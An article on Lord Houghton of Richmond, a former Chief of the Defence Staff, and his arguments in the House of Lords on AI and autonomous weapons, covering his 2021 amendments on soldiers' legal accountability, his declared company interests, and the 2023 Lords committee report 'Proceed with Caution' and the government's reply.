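# Lord Houghton of Richmond on AI in weapon systems

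## Houghton's career and the terms of the debate

Nick Houghton, Lord Houghton of Richmond, is a retired British Army officer who led the United Kingdom's armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff from 2013 to 2016. He has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, since 2017, and has spoken there about artificial intelligence in weapons since 2021. In 2023 he served on the Lords committee that examined the subject. He thinks Britain should continue developing such weapons, with caution, and that people should remain the deciding factor in the use of lethal force. He argues from military rather than engineering experience, and he has advised companies with an interest in military AI.

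### From the Green Howards to Chief of the Defence Staff

Houghton joined the Green Howards, a Yorkshire infantry regiment, in 1974. He took command of its 1st Battalion in 1991, served in Northern Ireland in 1993, and returned there in 1997 to command 39 Infantry Brigade during the peace process that led to the Good Friday Agreement. In October 2005 he became deputy commanding general of the American-led coalition force in Iraq. As Chief of Joint Operations from 2006 to 2009, he ran British deployments in Iraq and Afghanistan at the same time. Much of this service was among civilians, where a commander has to pay close attention to who may open fire and on what grounds. He draws on that experience in his later claim that armed forces like Britain's already closely regulate lethal force.

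Houghton became Vice-Chief of the Defence Staff in 2009 and Chief in July 2013, serving as Chief for three years. The Chief of the Defence Staff is the professional head of the armed forces and the main military adviser to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. People can easily overestimate how much the Chief decides. Defence Holdings (2025), a software company that Houghton now chairs, credited him in its appointment announcement with "securing" the 2015 settlement under which Britain spent 2% of its national income on defence. Houghton's own description of the job suggests that a Chief has less influence over such decisions.

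On 26 January 2023, Houghton described the role of the Chief of the Defence Staff in a Lords debate on the resilience of the armed forces, which Parallel Parliament's *43 Lord Houghton of Richmond debates involving the Ministry of Defence* reproduces from the official record. He said that ministers alone set the government's spending priorities and decide how much risk to the country is tolerable. The Chief's task is to get the most military capability out of the money ministers provide, to deploy that capability in support of their policy, and to tell them as accurately as possible how far it reduces the danger. On that last duty, Houghton wanted a Chief to be "loyally but brutally honest".

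Every year Houghton wrote privately and formally to the Prime Minister with his honest professional view of the state of the forces, in terms agreed with the heads of the services. In public he sometimes could not speak at all. At other times he defended decisions on money and equipment using scripts cleared by politicians, with which he was "not always entirely comfortable". He thought this restraint was largely defensible, since a government has reasons not to reveal its military weaknesses to enemies, its own troops or voters.

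So his public statements from 2013 to 2016 are an incomplete guide to what he thought at the time. He speaks more freely in the Lords, but those speeches are recollections by an interested party. He declined to reveal the detail of his private advice, so nobody outside government can compare the letters with his present account of them.

### The hollow force

While in office, Houghton warned publicly that Britain was drifting towards a "hollow force". He did so in December 2013, in his first annual lecture as Chief of the Defence Staff at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Thin Pinstriped Line's blog post *What the General Said Next* (2013) describes the yearly event as a chance to hear a candid assessment of the forces. *When the Chief of the Defence Staff gives a blunt warning*, written that week by the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft, quotes Houghton's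 central phrase: "exquisite equipment, but insufficient resources to man that equipment or train on it". Houghton added that the Royal Navy was "perilously close" to that condition. Ashcroft shared the concern, but noted that the government planned a large increase in reservists to offset some of the cuts in full-time personnel.

A defence budget is more or less fixed in any year, and a few very expensive ships and aircraft can take so much of it that savings have to come from the number of people, the quality of their training and the stocks of ammunition and spares. The force still looks formidable on paper but would run down quickly in a long, intense war. In the 2023 speech Houghton also said that the expensive platforms were bought perhaps more for international prestige and the domestic arms industry than to meet any rigorous assessment of threats. By his last letter to the Prime Minister,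 in the summer of 2016, he regarded hollowness as a fact rather than a risk, and the remaining question was whether ministers were content to live with it.

He thought matters had worsened by 2023. The war in Ukraine was testing stockpiles, British arms manufacturers relied on just-in-time supply, as supermarkets do, and the forces could not recruit or retain enough people.

All this underlies his later argument about AI. The idea is that a country that cannot afford many soldiers needs each one to be more effective. In June 2023, in an exchange about navy ships, he told a minister that military advantage would come increasingly from software rather than hardware. In July he described the armed forces as "increasingly lacking scale" and said that it would be wrong to deny them the advantage AI could bring.

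But a force short of people and shells could also recruit people and buy shells, and Houghton has pressed for that too. In June 2022 he asked whether the Ministry of Defence was reviewing its contracts so that industry could sustain a war, and in September he challenged a plan to shrink the Army Reserve by 10% over ten years. The January 2023 speech lists helping Britain become a "tech superpower" among the ambitions that the forces could not all meet on current funding. Advanced weapons can also become the exquisite equipment that uses up the budget. The hollow force is therefore a good reason to want large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, but a much weaker one to want AI weapons in general.

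### A seat in the Lords, and the companies

Houghton received a life peerage in November 2017 and took his seat on 12 December. Parallel Parliament's *Introduction* (2017) records that he signed an undertaking that day to abide by the House's Code of Conduct. He sits as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group. In June 2025, after the main speeches on AI, he became an honorary field marshal, the highest rank in the British Army. The promotion brought no command.

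Much of the House's detailed work happens in select committees, small groups of members appointed to examine a subject. A committee can draw on expertise that a single peer could not. According to the AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), its members used their twelfth evidence session to question a software engineer, a researcher from a centre that studies existential risk and a professor of international relations. After taking evidence, a committee publishes a report with recommendations, and the government answers in writing. In this case, the Defence Secretary presented the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) to Parliament.

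A select committee cannot make law or order the Ministry of Defence to do anything. The debate on its report does not change the law either. According to Parallel Parliament (2024), the motion of 19 April 2024 was only that the House "takes note" of the report. A committee's influence comes from persuasion and from obliging ministers to give their reasons in writing.

Houghton's advisory work for companies is relevant to how far his arguments are trusted. Speaking on AI on 24 July 2023, he drew attention to his advisory roles with Tadaweb, Whitespace and Thales (Parallel Parliament, *1 Lord Houghton of Richmond debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation*). Thales is a large French defence and electronics group; he described the other two simply as tech companies. He named the same three in the April 2024 debate and said that all of them had "some interest in the exploitation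 of AI for defence purposes" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). In March 2025, he again declared that he advised Thales UK (Parallel Parliament, *Future Defence Capability*).

The list has changed since. Parliament's biographical page for him, which is separate from the register of interests, had these company posts in August 2026:

| Company | Post | Dates |
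|---|---|---|
| Thales UK | Director | from 2019 |
| Draken | Director | from 2020 |
| Secure Cloud Plus | Chairman | from 2022 |
| ByzGen | Director | 2018 to 2025 |

The UK Parliament page *Lord Houghton of Richmond* lists his role at Thales as "Director", while Houghton himself has spoken of an advisory role. It omits Tadaweb, Whitespace and Defence Holdings. The page summarises his experience and is not the register, so the omissions are not evidence that he failed to register anything.

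Defence Holdings is the most significant of these ties. Houghton became its non-executive chairman on 1 October 2025, and Resilience Media (2026) still named him in that post the following year. He received 48,663,062 warrants with the appointment, which are rights to buy shares at 1.45 pence each for up to five years. That was the closing market price, so he could not have profited from the warrants on the day they were granted. Once they vest, they are worth about £487,000 to him for every penny by which the share price exceeds 1.45 pence. The company sells defence software, and Quartr's *Defence Holdings (ALRT) H2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), an automated digest of its results, lists a partnership with Whitespace to develop AI agents and a first paying contract with the Ministry of Defence.

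Houghton meanwhile sits on the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. On 17 June 2026 he attended a session where the witnesses included the ministry's National Armaments Director, according to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). Outside posts are ordinary in the Lords, and the rules mainly require members to disclose them.

UK Parliament's *Lord Soames of Fletching*, the disclosure entry for another peer, lists roles under "Remunerated employment" such as a senior advisership to a reinsurance broker, with the firm's name and trade. A listener can learn from this that a tie exists and in which direction it might influence the adviser's opinion, but not how much work the adviser does or whether they would have held the same opinion anyway.

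Houghton gave the hollow force warning in 2013, while still a serving officer and years before he took any of these posts, so they cannot explain it. The Defence Holdings warrants came too late to explain the speeches he made between 2021 and 2024. His advisory roles did overlap with his speeches on AI. They matter most to his step from "the forces are too small" to "the forces need more AI", which the 2013 warning does not settle. That step needs independent reasons, but the declared interests do not refute it.

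### What the words mean

Computer Weekly defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select, detect and engage targets "with little or no human intervention". One example is a warship's automatic defence against missiles. Its radar picks up a fast object closing on the ship, a computer checks the object's speed and course against stored criteria, and a gun or interceptor fires. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in a little over a minute, so the crew may switch the system to automatic and let it select targets. Another example is a drone that flies over a town for several hours, searches for enemy fighters with its cameras and attacks those it finds. Both systems fit the definition because nobody approves the individual target, but hardly anyone has the same worries about both.

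This is one reason why no definition has won agreement. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness argued against rushing to adopt one, because many of the proposed wordings would cover missiles in service since the 1980s. The witness added that autonomy need not involve intelligence, so a land mine could count as a "dumb" autonomous weapon. Computer Weekly reported after the Lords inquiry that the British government was reluctant to adopt even a working definition. Diplomats have the same problem on a larger scale. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York during 2025.

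International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties are fairly easy to meet for the ship, which is defending itself against incoming missiles. The main danger there is that the system mistakes an airliner for a missile. The duties are hard to meet over the town, where a man with a rifle may be a policeman or a fighter trying to surrender, and a lawful target may move next to a school bus within minutes. Someone has to judge whether the attack is still worth the harm, and people and states bear that duty under the law, whatever machine they use.

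Meaningful human control means that a person understands a weapon well enough, and has enough influence over its use of force, to be answerable for the result. Houghton has said that commanders need it both to keep humans accountable and to comply with humanitarian law. People disagree about how much is enough. A ship's captain who switches on an automated weapon system doesn't approve each shot, but knows what the system will fire at, chooses when to turn it on and can turn it off. Most people would call that control. A drone operator might approve every strike and still have less control, if approval means pressing a button within three seconds based on a blurred image. Houghton prefers the looser phrase "human agency", which means that people, not machines, are the deciding factor in the use of lethal force. It leaves open whether a person must decide on each shot or can make the decision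 when switching the system on.

The grey zone is hostile activity between states below the level of open war, such as disinformation, cyberattack or violence that a government can deny. Suppose that an enemy, instead of attacking the ship, circulates a fabricated video of it firing on a fishing boat. The ship may have to leave port, although no weapon has selected a target and there may be no armed conflict for humanitarian law to govern. Rules for autonomous weapons would not apply, even if AI had generated the whole video.

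## Legal protection for soldiers who use AI weapons: the amendments of 2021

In 2021 Houghton and three other peers tried to make the government review how AI and autonomy would affect the legal position of service personnel. They proposed much the same review in amendments to two Bills, but ministers resisted it each time and no version became law. The amendments would have required only a review and a report, and would not have given soldiers immunity or restricted any weapon.

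### What the amendments required

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a lawyer and former Labour Defence Secretary whom Houghton called his "one-time boss", led the effort. On 11 March 2021 he moved Amendment 32 to the Overseas Operations Bill, backed by Houghton and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer with a long interest in AI. All three sat on the 2023 committee. The government had introduced the Bill to protect service personnel from repeated investigations and weak claims after Iraq and Afghanistan. The Bill created a presumption against prosecuting them for conduct on operations abroad once five years had passed.

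The amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Overseas Operations (Service Personnel and Veterans) Bill Debate*, would have required the Secretary of State to commission a review within three months of the Act passing. The review would have examined what increasing autonomy meant "for legal proceedings against armed forces personnel" arising from overseas operations. It had to cover the protection and guidance personnel needed, changes needed in British and international law, and the technologies likely to come from the ministry, allies and private companies. A report to Parliament was due within a year of the review's start. The review would not have been neutral, because it also had to recommend "favourable legal environments" for British forces.

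Browne tested the Bill with the example of a drone pilot who supports troops abroad from a control room in Britain. The presumption against prosecution covered only people deployed on overseas operations, for things they did outside the British Isles, so it was unclear whether it covered the pilot. Browne thought a court might one day disagree with whatever answer a minister gave. He withdrew the amendment after the minister offered him a meeting and promised to answer peers' questions in writing.

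Browne brought it back as Amendment 59 to the Armed Forces Bill, which the Lords debated in Grand Committee on 8 November. Lord Craig of Radley, another former Chief of the Defence Staff, had joined the signatories. Grand Committee does not hold votes, so Browne withdrew the amendment again and returned on 23 November with Amendment 29. This version was no longer limited to overseas operations, so the review would include the pilot in Britain. The review would also cover Britain's part in efforts to agree a new treaty. Houghton's name is missing from the official list of amendments, UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2021). He told the House that he had had Covid and had "failed the IT test" of registering his name.

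Browne counted this as the fourth debate on the proposal or a variant of it. He withdrew it without a vote, although this time he could have forced one. The Act received royal assent on 15 December 2021, so the report would have been due by March 2023 at the latest.

### Who answers for a wrong target

Suppose a British captain in a headquarters abroad uses software that searches drone video for rocket launchers. It marks a lorry with 93% confidence. The lorry will reach a village in forty seconds. The captain sees long tubes on the back and approves the strike. The tubes turn out to be irrigation pipes, and five farm workers die.

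Baroness Goldie, the defence minister in the Lords, said on 1 November 2021 that "it is not possible to transfer accountability to a machine", according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems Debate* (2021). She is right, since nobody can prosecute software, but her statement doesn't settle which human is accountable.

The captain is the most obvious person to prosecute. Under the International Criminal Court Act 2001, British courts can try service personnel for war crimes committed anywhere. But to be guilty of the relevant crimes, the captain must have meant to attack civilians or known that the harm to them would be clearly excessive. An honest mistake normally meets neither condition. English criminal law also applies to service personnel abroad, so a charge of gross negligence manslaughter is possible in principle, though hard to prove in combat.

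International humanitarian law separately obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether the captain met that duty depends a good deal on whether the captain knew how often the software was wrong, whether anyone had tested it on farmland or only in desert, and whether there was time to ask for a second look.

The captain's commander is answerable for war crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. That rule doesn't apply to the commander if the captain committed no crime, and it doesn't cover the engineer who trained the software or the official who bought it. The bereaved families would probably sue the Ministry of Defence instead, either for negligence or under the Human Rights Act if Britain had enough control of the area for the European Convention on Human Rights to apply. Craig raised a harder case in Parallel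 Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill Debate* (2021), asking whether the loss of the official records would be any defence if a dead civilian's child grew up and sued the individuals who controlled or authorised the strike.

Browne asked whether the weapon, the soldier, the commanders, the manufacturer or the programmer would stand trial. He feared "war crimes with no war criminals to hold accountable". His fear is somewhat overstated for a case like the captain's, because there may have been no war crime. The same would be true if a human analyst had misread the pipes.

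Software changes the number of decisions and how hard they are to reconstruct afterwards. If the software is right 95% of the time and the captain approves 200 of its proposed strikes without catching an error, ten will hit the wrong target, and any of those could lead to an investigation. *Military Action Under Lawfare*, a Royal United Services Institute commentary reposted in part by Wired-Gov (2026), describes past investigations of British personnel overseas as producing very few convictions but many civil payouts. On that record, the captain is more likely to spend years under suspicion than to go to prison.

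Houghton said in March that personal liability would not cease but "may become considerably more opaque". He asked whether anyone had yet agreed the command relationships, authorities and delegations on which legal accountability would rest. He also worried that ministers were treating technology as the latest "alchemy" for making defence affordable, and might end up with forces that were "exquisite and unusable in equal measure".

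Lord Houghton never proposed excusing soldiers from the law. In a January 2021 speech, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he called vexatious claims a practical problem rather than a legal one. He blamed poorly resourced investigations and admitted a failure by the whole chain of command. In April he welcomed the government's decision to exclude war crimes from the presumption against prosecution.

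The January speech also says that the forces train people in the law by simplifying a complicated framework until the lawful act is also the instinctive one. Soldiers have long practice in judging whether a man with a rifle is a threat, but they have no comparable instinct for when to distrust a percentage on a screen. The captain could also err by rejecting the proposal, and then have to explain why a real launcher had killed British troops. Guidance on when to rely on the software would have been the most useful result of the review.

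### Law as a weapon

Houghton's speech of 8 November was mostly about adversaries. He said that Britain's enemies prefer grey-zone methods, including proxy terrorism and political assassination, and exploit the lack of a legal framework for them. He thought adversaries would likewise use AI and autonomous weapons without admitting it, while Britain held back because nobody had agreed what was permissible. He said this risked "allowing our enemies to win without fighting".

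He wanted Britain to stop treating law only as a constraint and to "go on the legal offensive", by which he meant using law to confirm Britain's own freedom of action and to restrain its enemies' malign activities. This practice is known as lawfare.

Earlier that year he had sounded much warier. In January he warned that making legal exceptions for British forces would surrender their moral advantage. In March he said that the law could not become "a weapon of decisive advantage" against vexatious claims. He did not flatly contradict himself, because those remarks concerned claims against British soldiers and the November speech concerned hostile states. But the positions are consistent only if the rules he wanted Britain to promote would also bind Britain. His reference to "internationally accepted norms" suggests that they would, though he did not say so explicitly.

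Law used as a weapon can also be a neutral restraint, up to a point. If Britain campaigned for a rule that every state must record who authorised each autonomous attack and show the record to investigators, the rule would suit a country with orderly command arrangements and hurt one that depends on deniable drones. Britain would be acting in its own interest, but the rule would still be neutral because it would also apply if a British strike hit the wrong lorry. If Britain instead argued that programming a weapon in advance counts as human control when a British officer does it but not when a Russian officer does, it would be using the law only as a weapon.

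Browne, drawing on his time as Defence Secretary, said that the laws of war work "because they are observed, not because they are enforced". If he is right, then even in the better case, a state that openly describes law as a weapon gives others a reason to treat its proposals as tactics. Browne said that Houghton's argument had slightly surprised him. He feared that he agreed with it, but wanted to think long and carefully before giving it unqualified support.

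Houghton also exaggerated the lack of law. Political assassination and sponsoring terrorism are already illegal. The Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the American military academy, notes that duties concerning sovereignty, non-intervention and human rights can apply even where humanitarian law does not. It agrees with Houghton that states can exploit uncertainty about when an armed conflict begins and about who did what, though a new rule would not reveal who had launched an unmarked drone.

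The defensive part of his case is stronger, because Britain does not need an adversary's agreement to tell its own forces what they may lawfully do with an autonomous weapon. The amendment would have been a first step towards doing so.

### A ministry without foresight

On 23 November Houghton supported the amendment for a different reason. He said he had spent "perhaps rather too much" of his later career in the Ministry of Defence and knew how it worked. In his account, the ministry spent most of its time managing immediate crises and very little on strategic foresight, then spent more time fixing the problems it had failed to foresee. He saw much of the Armed Forces Bill as an attempt to fix such problems.

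The periodic defence review was the exception. Houghton read the latest, the integrated review of March 2021, as a bet that technology would give Britain its military edge and allow it to reduce the size of its forces. Given that bet, he thought Parliament would be guilty of "gross negligence" if it did not create some way to monitor how the weapons and the rules for them evolved. He worried that peers would go back to counting ships, squadrons and tanks.

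This is partly a criticism of his own years at the top of the ministry, which makes it more believable, though he gave no example of a bad decision about AI. Browne was more alarmed about the generals. He cited Sir Richard Barrons, who led Joint Forces Command while Houghton was Chief and had said publicly that autonomous weapons were unstoppable. Browne doubted that ministers understood the technology well enough to properly control people who thought that way.

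Houghton spoke of holding the ministry to account "over the coming months and years", but the amendment required only one review and one report. An annual report would have matched his argument better.

### The government's reply

Goldie gave the fullest reply on 8 November, arguing that existing legal frameworks already protected personnel because they focus on "the action, rather than the tool". A soldier who fires on civilians is judged the same way whatever the weapon. She said the ministry examined every new capability for compliance with humanitarian law and would soon publish an AI strategy. She added that a review would quickly go out of date, and that staffing it would take people away from building the systems needed to handle AI properly.

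Browne conceded the point about the snapshot. Later that month, he disputed that the review would slow the ministry down, saying it was "just a compilation" of work the government should be doing anyway. He also complained that Britain, unlike the United States and others, does not publish its legal reviews of new weapons. Parliament therefore has to rely on the ministry's account of what they conclude.

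Goldie's principle is sound but limited. The captain's action was to trust a tool, and nobody can judge whether that was reasonable without knowing how the tool performs. Goldie partly acknowledged this when she included where responsibility for AI-related outcomes lies in the chain of command among the "vital questions" to which the government did not yet have all the answers. It is hard to see how personnel can have adequate legal protection while that question is open.

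The ministry published an AI policy paper in June 2022. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) records the principle that human responsibility for the use of AI, and the means of human control, must be clearly established in all cases. This gave the peers some of what they had wanted, but as a policy that a later government can rewrite rather than a legal duty.

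### The question of July 2026

The subject came up again on 7 July 2026, during Lords questions on international law and military conflicts. A peer said that human agency would remain "the paramount factor" in keeping AI-enabled and autonomous weapons within the legal and moral limits of war, and that this would increase both the burden on individual members of the forces and the need to protect them. The peer asked what the government was doing about this.

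The speaker was almost certainly Houghton. The transcript, Westminster Brief's *Military Conflicts* (2026), gives no names, but Westminster Brief's separate list of Houghton's contributions includes the question's opening words. The reply also uses "noble and gallant Lord", the form of address that peers use for former senior officers.

The speaker's question described international humanitarian law and the laws of armed conflict as "diverging", although these are two names for the same body of law. He most likely meant human rights law, which does diverge from the law of armed conflict. Under the law of armed conflict, a soldier may kill an enemy fighter because of who the fighter is. Human rights law generally permits killing only when it is absolutely necessary to protect life, and requires an investigation afterwards. RUSI's *Military Action Under Lawfare*, the commentary on past investigations,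 had criticised this clash between the two seven weeks earlier and urged Britain to return to the law of armed conflict alone. The speaker may instead have meant that countries now interpret the same rules differently.

The Attorney-General, Lord Hermer, replied that the government took AI in the use of armed force "enormously seriously". He said it brought opportunities and threats, and that Britain would work with allies on guidelines "and, if necessary, conventions". This was slightly more open than the position of the previous government, which in November 2021 had been unconvinced by calls for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but it was far from a promise. Hermer said nothing about protecting individual service personnel, which the question had asked about.

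A new Armed Forces Bill was then before the Lords. UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026) lists the amendments that peers had tabled by 23 July, and none concerns AI. Goldie, now in opposition, had proposed exempting personnel deployed overseas from the European Convention on Human Rights. This exemption is close to the legal exceptionalism that Houghton opposed in 2021. It would also do little for the captain, because claims under the Human Rights Act are brought against the ministry and the captain would still be subject to the criminal law.

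## The 2023 inquiry and the report "Proceed with Caution"

The government never held the review that peers sought in their 2021 amendments, but the House of Lords held its own inquiry in 2023. It set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January, and the committee published "Proceed with Caution" (HL Paper 16) on 1 December. The committee supported developing AI weapons, but asked the government to define them, keep them under human control and seek an international agreement on them. The government agreed about human control but refused to adopt a definition or seek an agreement. Ministers still held much the same position in 2025 and 2026.

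### The committee and its members

Lord Clement-Jones suggested the inquiry, and Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher and former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired it. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee had 13 members at its session of 8 June 2023: Lords Lisvane, Houghton, Clement-Jones, Browne, Fairfax of Cameron, Grocott, Hamilton of Epsom, Mitchell, Sarfraz and Triesman, Baronesses Doocey and Hodgson of Abinger, and the Bishop of Coventry.

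The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that sent in one of the submissions. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* records that members also visited Cambridge and Scotland. Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute were the committee's specialist advisers. The report has 36 conclusions and recommendations.

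A committee report is a single agreed text, so readers can't tell which member wanted which sentence. Members could also sign it without agreeing with all of it. In the April 2024 debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Hamilton said he was less keen on the passages about humanitarian law than he perhaps should be, "having signed up to the committee report". Houghton may also have had reservations. The recommendation on human control is the safest to attribute to him, because in that debate he called preserving human agency perhaps the most important of the findings.

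His questions to witnesses are better evidence of what he thought at the time. Members shared some of the questions out between them, so the arguments he added to his are the most revealing. At the first public session, on 23 March, he declared that he chaired or advised six defence and security businesses that used AI: Draken, SecureCloud+, Thales UK, Tadaweb, Whitespace and Rebellion Defense. He named only three of these in his later speeches on AI.

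### Delegating to a machine

At that session Houghton asked whether a person could delegate a decision to a machine and still be liable if it turned out badly. He thought delegation was "a far better option" when time was short and no bystanders were at risk. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, was uncomfortable with the word "delegation". He said an AI system built for one task is a tool that carries out a function but doesn't decide anything. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the more basic objection that some legal duties fall specifically on people, and that weighing civilian harm against military advantage depends on context, which algorithms handle badly (transcript of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee).

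By 20 April Houghton had changed his description, telling witnesses that nobody can delegate authority or judgment to a machine in the normal sense. Instead, he said, a commander is "authorising autonomy" and remains legally responsible, knowing the machine's capabilities, the risks and the context. This is an improvement because it doesn't treat the machine as a junior officer who could share the blame. But it relies heavily on what the commander knows when switching the system on. Houghton saw this, and asked the panel which risks a commander should consider at that point. He also suggested that authority over swarms of thousands of machines might have to stay with senior commanders.

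The transcript of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee records differing answers. Kenneth Payne of King's College London said that armies let junior people decide because they have trained them to think roughly as their commanders do, and that this doesn't really work with machines. Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at Fujitsu, thought armies relied less on trust than on training people, setting limits and checking results, and could do the same with machines. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe said the biggest risk was "our lack of understanding of risk". Officers earn promotion by flying aircraft or storming hills, not by understanding AI. If Black is right, many commanders could not yet give the informed authorisation that Houghton's account requires.

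### The exchange of 22 June

Houghton began his question on 22 June by admitting that the committee had reached a "dangerous stage" of false confidence in its knowledge. He then divided AI into three kinds: narrow, general and super-intelligent. The outcomes of a super-intelligent system would be beyond human comprehension, so a weapon that used one could not be permissible on a battlefield. Narrow and general systems could be permissible if people kept relevant control somewhere in the system. A narrow system used purely for a ship's self-defence in an obvious battle could have "almost full autonomy", because complying with humanitarian law there is relatively straightforward.

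General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, said he didn't recognise the third category. Researchers usually distinguish narrow AI, which does specific tasks, from artificial general intelligence, which could do any task better than a person and did not yet exist. Houghton accepted this and said definitions in the field were "elusive".

The correction matters because Houghton's categories confuse the kind of AI with the place where people use it. Software that picks out a man with a rifle in a crowded street is just as narrow as software that picks out a missile at sea.

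His test of comprehension is also hard to apply. "Fire at that lorry" is a comprehensible output, even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at it. A test of outputs would therefore exclude hardly any weapon, while a test of reasons could exclude weapons that use today's machine learning, whose workings are often opaque. Hinds had proposed banning weapons whose effects people could not sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Lubell had asked whether reliability mattered more, and gave the example of a weapon that circles over an area looking for radar signals. Its user doesn't know when or where it will strike, but may know that it will either hit a lawful target or destroy itself.

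Deverell gave a different reason for human control, which was that machines make mistakes. A vision system predicts whether an object is a tank or a bush, and is sometimes wrong. He could imagine a weapon that identified its target, chose the right munition and hit lawfully 100% of the time, but no such weapon existed. If each of those three steps worked 95% of the time, and failures were independent, the whole sequence would work only about 86% of the time. On this view, a person is there to catch errors, and would be less necessary if machines became more reliable than people.

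Tsvetelina Van Benthem, an international lawyer at Oxford, pointed out that the law of armed conflict doesn't contain the term "human control", so states could all endorse it while meaning quite different things. Seventy states had similarly called for appropriate human judgment and control in a 2022 joint statement, while acknowledging that states would differ over what was appropriate. She wanted lawyers to examine each existing duty separately and ask, for example, whether the ban on attacking civilians covers only intentional attacks or also reckless ones. Deverell doubted that anyone could write rules for every scenario, but he welcomed clearer principles (transcript of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee).

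### Where Houghton differed from the report

Some of Houghton's other questions differed in emphasis from the committee's conclusions. In March he said that the ministry's emerging policy seemed "fully compliant" with the witnesses' concerns. Lubell thought the policy's headlines were reasonable, but wasn't convinced that enough people were working out what they meant in practice. The committee's view was closer to Lubell's, and it concluded that the government had not lived up to its aim to be "ambitious, safe, responsible".

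On 8 June Houghton argued that existing rules could be extended to cover AI on the battlefield, and that AI posed "far greater risks" in the grey zone, through faked truths, rigged elections and attacks on food and energy supplies. Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, broadly agreed but preferred to assess each risk separately. He recalled that after the Salisbury attack Russia spread about two dozen rival stories to drown out the British account, and said AI could do the same on an industrial scale. Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a scientist who had worked at the Ministry of Defence, also agreed with Houghton. Hodgson later explained that the committee had limited time and kept to lethal weapons. Its recommendations therefore do little about the grey-zone risks that most concerned Houghton.

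### The recommendations and the government's reply

The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons that distinguished fully from partially autonomous systems. Once activated, a fully autonomous system could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A partially autonomous system would have some autonomy in those functions. The committee argued that Britain could hardly make policy or negotiate properly without a definition, and that other states had adopted flexible ones.

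The UK government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapon systems. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it argues that others would use such a definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some systems, and it calls such a treaty a threat to British defence interests. It also objects that the definition would cover systems that could act autonomously even if their operators never allowed them to.

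The second objection has some force, but a definition need not lead to a ban. Hinds had described a broad definition that deliberately included existing ship defences, with bans on only a smaller group of the weapons it covered. Without a definition, the government's own assurances are also hard to check. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, told the Lords in April 2024 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Hamilton had said in the same debate that Phalanx, a gun on most major Royal Navy ships, could identify incoming targets and open fire automatically. In that mode it would arguably be fully autonomous by the committee's definition.

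The government accepted the committee's recommendation on human control, at least in principle. The committee had asked for control at every stage from design to deployment, especially in selecting and attacking targets, because people have to be accountable and "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Unlike Deverell's reason, this one would still apply to a machine that never made mistakes. The government promised meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and said that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city, which is close to Houghton's ship example. But this involvement can include decisions by people far from the battlefield, and the government set no minimum level of involvement for the person using the weapon.

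The government also accepted that operators needed training, and said it would explore licensing them. The committee wanted thresholds that would trigger a new legal review of weapons that continue to learn after deployment, but the government said only that a new review would be appropriate after a material change.

The government sidestepped the committee's recommendation that Britain lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to the weapons. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) gives the reasons for the recommendation: AI could shorten the time for decisions, enemies could hack it or corrupt its training data, and people could mistake its statistical correlations for facts. The government replied that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in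 our strategic systems". If an AI warning system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and the Prime Minister had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, as the government promised, but this is the kind of danger the committee wanted to prevent.

The committee also called for Britain to lead efforts towards swift agreement on an effective international instrument prohibiting weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. The government refused this as well. It said existing law was sufficient and that the best forum was the group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. The committee had found that preference "surprising", since the group had produced no substantive results in the previous year. The government had, however, co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons there in March 2023. Minto went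 further in the debate, saying that a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries".

The committee proposed an independent group of experienced executives to overhaul how the ministry buys AI. It had heard widespread concern about the existing process and found that the ministry's salaries were around half of what companies offered. The government mostly deflected. It agreed that change was needed, pointed to reforms already under way and said it would consider outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". On pay, it offered more flexible allowances and a new official responsible for AI skills.

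The last group of recommendations concerned public consent. The committee thought AI weapons needed democratic endorsement, and asked for public engagement, time and information for Parliament, annual figures for AI spending and more openness from the ministry's AI ethics panel. The government accepted the request for openness, and by April 2024 it had published the panel's membership, terms of reference and the minutes of all six meetings. It agreed that Parliament mattered but offered no new way to hold ministers to account, and said that defence did not usually consult the public. It also said the spending figures were extremely hard to produce because AI is built into larger systems, but Minto gave the Lords estimates of £115 million for AI research over three years and about £400 million for activities beyond raw research.

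Lisvane gave the government's reply "two cheers". Mitchell called it "tepid and, on occasion, wrong", and complained that the government had ignored his request for a formal way to keep the report up to date.

### The criticism from Drone Wars UK

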